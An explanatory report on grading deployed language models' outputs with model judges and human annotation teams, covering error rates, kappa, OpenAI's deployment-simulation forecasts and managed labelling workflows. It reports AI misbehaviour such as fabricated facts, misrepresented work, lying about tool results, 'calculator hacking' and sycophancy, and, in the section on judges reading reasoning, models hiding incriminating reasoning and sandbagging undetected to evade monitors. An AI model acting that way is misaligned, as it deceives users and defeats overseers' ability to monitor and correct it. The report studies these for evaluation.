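# Grading AI outputs in production with language-model judges and human evaluation teams: methods, biases and reliability checks

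## What it means to label a production output

Grading in production means checking, on a sample of real conversations, how well a deployed language model answers its users. A production output is a response the model gave to a real user rather than to a test question. A grader reads the output and labels it with a verdict, such as "contains a factual error" or "four out of five". The grader can be a person, called an annotator in this report, or a language model, known in the field as a judge. Both use a rubric, the written criteria for the verdict.

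### Why companies grade real traffic

Developers also test models before release, mostly with prompts that someone wrote or picked because they are hard. Hard prompts are good for finding out whether a model can fail but are a poor guide to how often it does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, says that GPT-5.5 stayed within the harassment policy on 82.2% of a set of difficult conversations, a failure rate of nearly 18%. On conversations broadly representative of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would count as potential violations of that policy before any other safeguard stepped in. The first rate is roughly 300 times the second, but they can both be right because OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that earlier models handled badly.

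OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists three weaknesses of conventional tests. They cover only the failures someone thought to test for, they over-represent situations that have already gone wrong, and models increasingly recognise them as tests and may behave differently as a result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

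Companies use the labels to calculate failure rates, like the harassment figure above, and to compare versions of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early live trials, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) was 69% rarer among free users than with the previous model and 75% rarer among paying users. Labels also inform decisions about whether to release a model. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge labelled those replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the same judge labelled real traffic. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for difficult prompts covering the same categories.

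*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a team that ran customer-service agents through batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The graders caught failed tool calls before any customer encountered them. The simulation faked the systems that change customers' records, so errors there could not show up, and the team also kept grading live conversations.

### Category, score and pairwise choice

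Suppose a customer tells a shoe shop that she returned a pair of boots three weeks ago and hasn't received a refund. The shop's model politely replies that refunds arrive within five working days and that she should ask her bank. In fact, the shop has fourteen days to issue a refund after a parcel reaches the warehouse, and the order record, which the model could have opened, shows that no parcel has arrived.

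A grader using categories picks a label from a fixed list, which here would be "policy misstated". A grader using scores places the reply on a scale, such as a five-point rubric for helpfulness, where it might get a 2 because it is courteous and on topic but sends the customer to the wrong place. For a pairwise choice, the grader needs a second reply to the same message, perhaps from a newer version of the model. If that reply explains that the warehouse has not registered the parcel and asks for the tracking number, the label would be "newer reply better".

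Category labels give a rate ("3% of replies misstate a policy"), scores give an average, and pairwise choices give a win rate. A win rate suits a choice between two versions, but it doesn't show whether either is good. If both replies misstated the refund policy, one of them would still win. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) makes the same distinction between judging preference and judging accuracy, and notes that many teams build a pipeline for accuracy and later reuse it to compare models.

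Pairwise comparison is also hard to scale. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so three versions make three pairs and ten make 45. Scoring each output separately avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may drift when the company changes its judge model.

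Graders also need to agree on what each score means. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, a language model rated customers' sentiment from 1 to 5. One customer wrote, "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?", referring to a promotional voucher. The model rated this 1, for neutral, but annotators rated it 2 because they knew from experience that people who ask about a failed promotion are usually a little annoyed. These ratings describe the customer's message, but rubrics for grading replies have the same problem.

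### Random error and bias

The effect of grading mistakes on a total depends on whether they cancel out. Random error varies in direction, so it tends to cancel. For example, a grader might give a reply a 3 today but a 4 tomorrow, or a sample might happen to include too many bad conversations. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If 2% of outputs are bad, a perfect grader's estimate from 1,000 labels will typically be within about 0.44 percentage points of the true rate. With 100,000 labels, the typical error falls to 0.044 points.

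Bias shifts labels in the same direction every time. A judge may give extra credit to long answers or to its own outputs (self-preference), and an annotator may habitually pass borderline cases. Collecting more labels narrows the margin of error around the biased estimate but doesn't reduce the bias.

Repeating the measurement does not expose a consistent bias either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that a judge which always picked the first of two answers would give the same verdicts on every rerun. They found milder cases among real judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for consistency between runs, where 1 is perfect, but favoured one position by more than ten percentage points.

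The release forecasts described above have a similar problem. Williams and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million conversations, so random error is small for all but the rarest misbehaviours. But the same judge labelled both the forecast and the outcome. A close match between the two is good evidence that the replayed conversations resemble real ones. It would look just as close, though, if the judge missed half of all deceptive replies in both. The researchers acknowledge that their rates are the output of a fixed procedure that they had validated but that "may be imperfect".

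### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

For a yes-or-no label, prevalence is the share of outputs that truly have the property. Sensitivity is the share of those outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of the other outputs that the grader does not flag.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% grades 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are bad. It correctly flags 90 of the bad outputs, but it also flags 2% of the 9,900 good ones, which adds 198 false alarms. The measured failure rate is therefore 288 in 10,000, or 2.88%, when the true rate is 1%, and more than two thirds of the flags are wrong. Grading ten million outputs would give the same 2.88%, because a larger sample does not correct the grader's errors.

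This can happen even if the grader has no bias in either direction and its individual mistakes are random. False alarms outnumber misses because there are so many more good outputs than bad ones. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule that an imperfect judge's raw rate is too high when the property is rare and too low when it is common. For the grader above, the switch happens at a prevalence of about 17%. Most failures that companies track in production are far rarer than that, so raw rates will usually be too high unless specificity is close to perfect.

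Grader errors also distort comparisons between versions. If a new version halves the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the rate measured by the same grader falls from 2.88% to 2.44%, an improvement of 15% instead of 50%. Formulas can correct this distortion when the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known. But a grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades, and Fiedler found a case in which a correction that assumed equal error rates ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

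Sensitivity also depends on which cases go into the test. OpenAI checked the judge that monitors its coding agents against transcripts that people had labelled on a severity scale from 0 to 4. On 21 transcripts that people had labelled 3, the judge assigned 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 that people considered borderline cases of level 3, it did so 69% of the time. Quoting the first figure alone would give a misleading idea of what the judge misses, which matters because human reviewers mainly see transcripts at levels 3 and 4.

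### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires knowing the correct labels. Often a company has only two graders' labels for the same outputs and wants to know how closely they match. When failures are rare, the obvious measure, the percentage of outputs on which the graders agree, is close to useless.

Say a judge and an annotator each label 1,000 outputs. Each flags 20, and they have 5 of those flags in common.

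| | Annotator flags | Annotator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Judge passes | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge and the annotator agree on 5 + 965 = 970 outputs, or 97%, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with this annotator on 98%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

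kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each label. If both flagged 2% of outputs at random, they would both flag an output 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time and both pass it 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time, for a total of 96.08%. Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0092 / 0.0392, or about 0.23. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is exactly what the judge that never flags gets. At 0.23, the agreement between these two graders is only modestly better than chance.

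Both graders in the example report a 2% failure rate, although each flags 15 outputs that the other passes. These disagreements would be obvious to someone planning to fix the flagged outputs, but they cancel out in the rate, so someone who only wanted that figure might never notice them.

Kappa's weakness is that it varies with prevalence. The grader from the previous section has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. On a sample where half the outputs are bad, its raw agreement with the true labels is 94% and kappa is 0.88. On a sample where 1% are bad, raw agreement rises to 97.9% but kappa drops to 0.46, even though the grader is no worse. A kappa from a balanced test set therefore does not apply to production traffic, and kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of labels. In the Alibaba study, the model and the annotators agreed on 87.39% of a 500-item sample, with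 a kappa of 0.82. If that is the ordinary form of kappa, chance agreement was only about 30%, because the ratings were spread over several values.

### Where judges came from, and why people are still needed

Measuring rare failures takes many labels. OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.056% for harassment. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 turns would more likely than not contain no cases. Collecting about 100 cases would mean labelling about 180,000 turns, which would take around 6,000 hours at two minutes each. Even with judges, OpenAI does not expect its replayed conversations to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

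Zheng and colleagues named the use of language models to grade outputs "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023 and published the first systematic study of it. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had both GPT-4 and 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, compare the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 85% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, but people often disagreed on this task. The study measured helpfulness on questions written for the benchmark and, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledged, largely neglected safety. It did not show that a judge can find one bad reply in two thousand.

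The judges of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4 was, but evaluation still requires annotators, because a judge's bias can only be detected by comparing its labels with labels from another source. Lee and colleagues define the true label as the one people would give, and they estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have also labelled. Annotators have biases too, so a disagreement does not show which label is right. When OpenAI compared its factuality judge for GPT-5 with human checkers, the two agreed on 75% of claims. Staff then reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the judge tended to catch more errors than the people did, which may well be true but again relied on human judgment.

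The amount of human labelling needed depends on its purpose. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators on a given task. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. At least one model passed with some prompt on nine of the paper's ten datasets, but results varied with the model, the prompt and the task. A sample of that size would probably contain no cases of a failure that affects one reply in a thousand. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), the judge supplements human labels instead of replacing them. The judge labels every output and people label a subsample, with more of the human labels going to the kinds of output where the judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

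## How a language model labels production traffic

Williams and colleagues describe their deployment simulation in enough detail to follow the labels from the original conversations to the published rates. They replayed old conversations with a new model and used the same method to label the replays and real traffic. The researchers sampled conversations, removed identifying data, fixed a list of categories, wrote and froze a judge prompt for each, ran the judge and counted the labels.

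### Sampling and removing identifying data

The researchers randomly sampled users' messages rather than whole conversations, and the judge labelled only the reply to each sampled message. Long conversations were more likely to appear in the sample because they contain more messages.

All the messages came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API through which other companies build on the models. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their software could not yet process. They studied only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before replying. The rates therefore exclude replies from the separate, faster model that OpenAI described at GPT-5's launch as answering most questions.

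Because of these exclusions, the rates don't directly measure the traffic of a company that builds a customer-service agent on the API. People may also choose Temporary Chat for their most sensitive conversations, so the sample may contain too few of the cases where a bad reply about self-harm would do the most damage.

Software removed account identifiers and identifying details before the evaluation, and OpenAI published only totals. This protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the labels against the conversations.

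The sample included about 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 conversations came from two weeks in March 2026. With random sampling on this scale, nearly all the replies the judge labels are harmless. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for it. For example, a company might use a classifier that needs little compute to pick out the riskiest 1% of traffic, label all of it, and label one in a hundred of the other conversations. Each failure in the second group would then count as a hundred. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating. A company can estimate a failure rate from conversations found this way only if it knows how likely each one was to be picked.

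### Fixing the categories and the prompts

The list had 20 categories. Eleven covered content that OpenAI's policies forbid or restrict, such as hate, sexual content and unsafe replies about self-harm. The other nine mostly covered dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as falsely claiming to be working in the background.

A fixed list of failures covers only those that someone has already named, so before fixing theirs, the researchers ran an automated audit that searched the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Their main test case was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had searched the web. The audit found this behaviour in a replay of the GPT-5.1 release, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is limited because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour.

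The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The researchers calculated that the audit should have caught any new behaviour in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 turns. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 turns and would almost never appear fewer than ten times. But the calculation assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears ten times, and a single success with calculator hacking isn't enough to establish that.

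The researchers then gave each category its own judge prompt and froze the prompts before measuring anything. Small wording changes can move borderline cases in or out of a category, so a team that edited its prompts after seeing the results could make almost any forecast look accurate. The judge was GPT-5 Thinking, set to high reasoning effort. If it checked every GPT-5.4 conversation for all 20 categories, it produced about 14 million verdicts for that model alone.

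### From labels to rates

The last step is to divide the number of flagged replies by the number of replies graded. The table gives rates per 100,000 turns for eight of the categories. The forecast comes from GPT-5.4's replies to old GPT-5.2 conversations.

| Category | What the judge looks for | GPT-5.2, real traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
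| Misrepresented work | Claims to have done a task it has not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | Produces sexual content that the policy forbids | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | Produces abuse or threats against a person or group | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
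| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser for sums while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm | Gives unsafe help involving self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The judge flags a reply for a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning shows that it knew better. A wrong date doesn't count if the model believed it was right. GPT-5.4 may therefore have given many more false answers than the 322 in 100,000 shown in the first row.

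The rates are also per turn, and most conversations have several turns. If each reply had the same independent risk, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 6% chance of containing a fabricated fact. But failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share of affected conversations smaller.

The rates for the rarest categories are based on very few flags. A rate of 3.7 in 100,000 is about 26 flags in 700,000 turns, and GPT-5.2's rate of 5.1 is about ten flags in 200,000. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the table does not show that unsafe replies about self-harm became rarer. In the earlier deployments, the typical category's rate also varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next, although OpenAI was changing the models' instructions during those months.

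The forecasts varied in accuracy. The researchers accurately predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, but they expected the rate of fabricated facts to fall by half, and it rose by a fifth. Their forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. According to OpenAI, the typical forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the assumption that nothing changes between models, but they did not. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates moved by at least half. Its 92% success rate at predicting the direction of large changes is based on 13 predictions, 12 of them correct. When small changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right, compared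 with 16 for the difficult prompts.

People also made a mistake in the final step, when the researchers entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The error made their own method look better, and they found and corrected it after seeing the results.

### What the judge can read

For the forbidden-content categories, the judge sees the conversation and the reply. For the dishonesty categories, it also sees the full reasoning that the graded model wrote before answering, because some of the definitions depend on that reasoning. A judge could not tell from the reply alone whether the model knew that a statement was false.

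Outside auditors usually can't obtain this reasoning, so Williams and colleagues tested how much it matters. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 shared with users' consent. Three GPT-5-series models each rewrote the final reply in 100,000 of the conversations, and the judge labelled the dishonesty categories with and without the reasoning. Compared with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic, the resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

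Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar comparison on five models. When the judge could not read the reasoning, the average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it was about three times larger. This makes sense because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain. The judge could still see tool calls, so it could notice, for instance, when a model claimed to have run a search but had not.

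The reasoning may still matter despite these results. The WildChat conversations were two or three years old, so the estimates were well off even with the reasoning, and errors that large could easily hide a moderate effect. The comparison also used total rates, and a judge without the reasoning might flag different replies but reach a similar total. Finally, the real-traffic rates came from a judge that read the reasoning, so the test measured how well the judge without it reproduced those rates, which may themselves be wrong.

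The evidence is clearer from tests that score individual verdicts. In a section added to the GPT-5 system card in April 2026, OpenAI reports results from 13 evaluations in which one copy of GPT-5 Thinking tried to detect particular behaviours in another copy's work. The monitoring copy did substantially better when it could see the other copy's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and final answers.

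But the reasoning is only useful if it reflects what the model is doing, and this has become less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the next system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring even better in some tests. He expects this monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most, but accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular sabotage attempts.

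Comparing fabrication rates across model generations can mislead if the judge relies on the model's reasoning to detect fabrication. If a newer model fabricates facts as often as its predecessor but stops mentioning it in its reasoning, the measured rate would fall. Freezing the judge's prompt would not prevent this, because the change is in the model being graded.

### Why a good forecast does not validate the judge

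Because one judge labelled both the forecast and the real traffic, cases that it misses equally often in each lower both rates without affecting how well they match. False alarms are worse because they make the forecast look better than it is. The rate that a judge reports is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

where the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity.

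Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replayed turns and 30 of every 100,000 production turns, so a forecast based on the replayed turns is too low by a factor of three. Suppose also that the judge catches every case of misbehavior but wrongly flags 50 good replies per 100,000. It would then flag about 60 replayed turns and 80 production turns per 100,000, and the forecast would seem to be off by only a third. These false alarms would also hide real changes between models, so a forecast of no change would look more accurate than it is.

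These errors are likely to be similar in the replay and the real conversations because the same model wrote the replies in both. If some of its phrasing leads the judge to mislabel replies, that phrasing will probably appear in both sets.

Using one judge was still a sensible choice for testing the simulation, because with two different judges the researchers could not have ruled out the judges as the cause of any differences. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so the model, the conversations and the judge were all the same as in real use. Any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay setup, such as tools that behaved differently. Differences in the setup caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

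The flag rates limit how many false positives the judge can have produced. It flagged 3.7 turns in 100,000 for self-harm, so even if every flag was wrong, its specificity is above 99.996%. High specificity is easy to reach here because most conversations have nothing to do with self-harm. All 26 or so flags could still be wrong, but one person could read them in an afternoon.

Missed cases are much harder to find. If the judge flagged only half of the unsafe replies, another 26 would be among the roughly 700,000 turns it passed. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those turns at random would have less than a 4% chance of finding even one unsafe reply.

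Williams and colleagues reused judges that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but their paper gives no sensitivity or specificity for any of the 20 categories. OpenAI did publish error rates for an earlier judge that checked models' reasoning for signs of deception. In an internal test, this judge caught 84% of deceptive conversations, and 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% depends on how common deception was in the test set, so it may not hold for real traffic. On conversations representative of real use, the judge flagged about 4.8% of replies from the older o3 model and 2.1% from GPT-5 Thinking.

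Reading the flagged replies can also show that a judge is following its rubric too literally. For example, leaving out citations that the instructions required was one kind of deception that became more common with GPT-5 Thinking, but in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite. OpenAI found plainer grader errors when it investigated why GPT-5.2 Instant appeared less resistant than its predecessor to prompts designed to get around its refusals. These errors explained some of the apparent failures, but the rest seemed to be a real decline.

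### Measuring sycophancy in live trials

A company can also measure a new model on real users before fully releasing it, by giving it to some of them while the others keep the old one. Both models handle real traffic, so the company doesn't have to simulate tools or assume that old conversations resemble new ones. The disadvantage is that some users receive the bad replies.

OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5's main model in two ways. In a random sample of replies from early trials, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they could provoke sycophancy, the average score fell by 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052. The similar size of these improvements is reassuring, although how often sycophancy occurs and the average score on selected messages are different measures.

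The live results are hard to interpret further because OpenAI reported only relative falls. A 69% drop could be from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. OpenAI also did not say who or what labelled the replies.

OpenAI also scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training and rewarded the model according to the scores. A model trained this way learns to avoid whatever the scoring method detects. If the live measurement relied on a similar judge, any flattery that the judge fails to detect could have survived training and gone uncounted in production. The fall in sycophancy may well be real, but labels from a different source would be stronger evidence of it.

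### What system cards disclosed in late 2026

OpenAI soon began including deployment simulation in its published safety reports. In the GPT-5.6 system card from July 2026, OpenAI uses it to forecast changes in disallowed content. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

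That result is harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Some of the improvement could come from the judge missing misbehaviour that it would have detected before. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real, but OpenAI cautions that the model's awareness of being tested limits what those tests can show.

With Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring all external use of the model that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Checking everything eliminates sampling error and makes very rare failures much easier to find, but it doesn't reduce the judge's own mistakes. Developers may also choose to accept more false alarms from a monitor meant to stop harmful actions than from a judge meant to estimate a rate. OpenAI warns readers not to compare most scores across system cards because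 its policies, graders and test sets change.

Other developers' reports can be harder to relate to everyday use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 presents its results as pre-deployment evaluations. For example, Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless responses to single messages slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. A customer could use this to compare the two models, but not to estimate how many harmful replies to expect in a million real conversations. That would require knowing how often people make such requests and how the model responds to the ones real users write.

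## How a managed human evaluation team labels outputs

A company that wants people to label its model's replies can use its own staff or pay a provider. In a managed arrangement, the company (the client) decides what to measure and supplies the conversations. The provider recruits and trains annotators, assigns the work, checks it and returns the labels. Both sides work from written guidelines containing the rubric, examples and instructions for difficult cases. If the shoe shop from the earlier example leaves its fourteen-day refund rule out of the guidelines, an outside annotator can't know that the model got the rule wrong.

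### Who does the labelling

Open crowdsourcing offers small tasks to anyone who signs up and passes the entry test, if there is one. The best-known marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which had more than 500,000 workers. AWS's guide *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* describes this crowd as typically the fastest option. But clients have little control over how the workers do their tasks. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Swiss researchers in which up to 46% of the workers used AI models to do their tasks. A company that hired such workers to check its model judge could end up comparing one model's labels with another's.

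A provider's managed team is more stable and works under supervision. One vendor's listing on AWS Marketplace advertises more than 5,500 full-time staff, who work in shifts in India, Bhutan and the United States. A client can also form a private team from its own employees. The shoe shop's customer-service staff already know the refund rules, but they can't answer customers while they are labelling.

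Some outputs need contracted experts to grade them, because a layperson can't tell whether a contract clause or a cancer treatment plan is sound. *JudgmentBench*, a 2026 study of how to grade legal work, used 51 lawyers. Eleven worked at two large American law firms, and the others came through the data company Snorkel AI. Providers increasingly supply such experts. TechRepublic names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer companies, many of which focus more directly on AI training, evaluation and specialist feedback.

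### Writing the rubric

The client must first decide whether annotators should apply its rules or their own judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives examples of both from research on training models with human ratings. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and banned only a few who did very poor work. DeepMind's researchers asked annotators about specific rules, such as not offering financial advice.

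A shop that wants to count how often replies misstate its refund policy needs to give annotators written rules. If it wants to know whether replies irritate customers, it may learn more from annotators' own reactions. This choice also affects how the provider should treat disagreement. If two annotators apply a written rule differently, one of them has probably made a mistake or the rule is unclear. But customers may well share annotators' disagreements about tone, and removing the annotators in the minority would hide that.

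Rules that look clear are often ambiguous. Suppose the rubric tells annotators to flag any reply that misstates the refund policy, and a reply gives the fourteen-day rule correctly but overlooks that the parcel never reached the warehouse. One careful annotator could flag it and another could pass it. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, recommends screening a draft guideline against a checklist before annotators see it. This closes most gaps before the client uses experts' time on them, but it misses any kind of gap the checklist doesn't cover.

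### Qualifying annotators and running a pilot

Providers often test candidates on the task itself. *MultiProSE* (2025), a collection of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, gave 15 candidates an exam before the main work began.

The annotators who pass then label a small pilot batch. In *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, experts all summarised the same pilot papers and reviewed one another's work to agree on what counted as a paper's core claim. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of how researchers manage labelling, advises using the pilot to check whether the annotators are the right type for the job, and revising the guidelines based on their feedback. If the revision changes what counts as a failure, the team has to redo the pilot labels to match the later ones.

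A pilot can take up much of the schedule. *StarFlow* (2025), a study of models that turn sketches into software workflows, used a commercial labelling company for three months. The researchers spent the first month on a pilot, reviewing the annotators' work in detail and sending back corrections.

### Hidden gold items

Gold items are outputs with labels that the client already trusts. The provider mixes them unmarked into the ordinary work and uses each annotator's score on them to estimate the accuracy of that person's other labels.

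For *MultiProSE*, the researchers set aside about 400 gold texts and added 100 to each round. They told annotators which gold texts they had mislabeled, and discarded the work of anyone who scored below 70%. This feedback helps annotators learn, but it also reveals which texts are gold, so a long job needs a steady supply of new gold texts.

The number of gold items matters because good annotators can score badly by chance. Someone who labels 75% of texts correctly would score below 70% about one time in ten on 100 gold items, and about one time in five on 20. Small jobs can easily have too few gold items. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), a study of how well models summarise books, used hidden checks for 5–10% of the questions in each crowd task. At 10%, an annotator would have to answer 1,000 questions to see 100 checks.

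The provider also has to include many known failures among the gold items. Failures are so rare in production traffic that if the gold items had the same mix, an annotator could pass everything unread and still score well. The provider has to score the known failures separately to find out whether annotators catch them.

Pairwise choices may have no correct label to check against. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that annotators differ in their preferences, which makes the usual accuracy checks hard to apply. A provider can still use pairs in which one reply is plainly worse, but these show only whether annotators are paying attention and may not predict how well they handle close cases.

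### Several annotators and adjudication

Providers often give the same output to two or three annotators and then settle any disagreement, a step known as adjudication. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how researchers report their labelling, sorts the methods into majority votes, votes weighted by reliability, a third annotator who breaks ties, a decision by an expert, and discussion until the annotators agree. Some projects keep all the annotators' labels instead of choosing one.

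The right way to handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Suppose two annotators pass the shoe shop's refund reply because it is polite and plausible, while a third checks the order record and flags it. A majority vote would pass the reply, but an expert who read the third annotator's reason would probably flag it. When annotators differ in taste, there may be no mistake to correct. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of models' writing, averaged two people's scores for each text to preserve both opinions.

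*Thomson* recommends that annotators label independently before they discuss anything, then reconcile selected items, rather than all of them, after the full round. If they talk first, their agreement is weak evidence that the guidelines are clear. In *ADRA-Bank*, two experts labelled each item separately, and a third, senior expert compared their versions. The first two agreed on 96% of items, calculated before the third stepped in.

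An adjudicator who reviews only disagreements won't see the errors that all annotators make. If two annotators each overlook 20% of failures for unrelated reasons, they will both overlook about 4% of failures. If an unclear rule causes their mistakes, they may both overlook the same 20%.

Other providers use successive reviews instead. In the *StarFlow* project, every annotation went through at least three review stages, the first by an experienced annotator and the second by a quality specialist. Successive reviews are good for catching slips, but a reviewer who can see the first label may be inclined to accept that label. Approval at each stage is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct than several people choosing it separately.

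### Delivery and acceptance

AWS's *Use Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth Plus to Label Data* describes a managed job from start to finish. AWS ran the service until June 2026, and clients mainly used it to label training data, but a job that grades outputs needs similar steps. The client described its task, and AWS staff designed the workflow and ran a pilot before AWS quoted a price for the full job. This order makes sense because the pilot shows how long each label takes.

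After signing the contract, the client sent data in batches of up to 10,000 files. AWS returned a sample of the labels from each finished batch. The client could comment on individual labels before accepting or rejecting the whole batch, and could not undo either decision. Rejected batches went back for rework.

Sample reviews work better for common errors than for rare ones. Suppose 1% of the replies in a batch of 10,000 are bad and the annotators miss half of them. The batch then contains 50 wrong labels, and a client who checks 100 labels at random has about a 60% chance of finding none. The client could easily accept a batch whose measured failure rate is half the true rate. Checking extra items that annotators found difficult would help, as would adding known failures to the batch before labeling.

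### Human evaluation on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from many developers, includes a tool for human evaluation. AWS's *Create a human-based model evaluation job* explains how a client sets up a job with its own team. The client uploads up to 1,000 prompts and chooses one or two models to grade. It can also upload replies a model has already given, so the team can grade production outputs. The client then invites annotators by email, writes their instructions and assigns up to three people to rate each prompt.

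The client picks a rating method for each quality it wants to measure. AWS's *Review a human-based model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock (console)* describes five of these methods.

| Method | What the annotator does | What the report shows |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Marks each reply acceptable or unacceptable | Percentage of ratings that are thumbs up |
| Five-point scale, single reply | Rates how strongly they approve of the reply | Histogram of ratings |
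| Five-point scale, two replies | Rates how strongly they prefer one reply | Histogram of preference strength |
| Choice buttons | Picks the better reply | Percentage of choices each model won |
| Ordinal rank | Ranks the replies, starting at 1 | Histogram of ranks |

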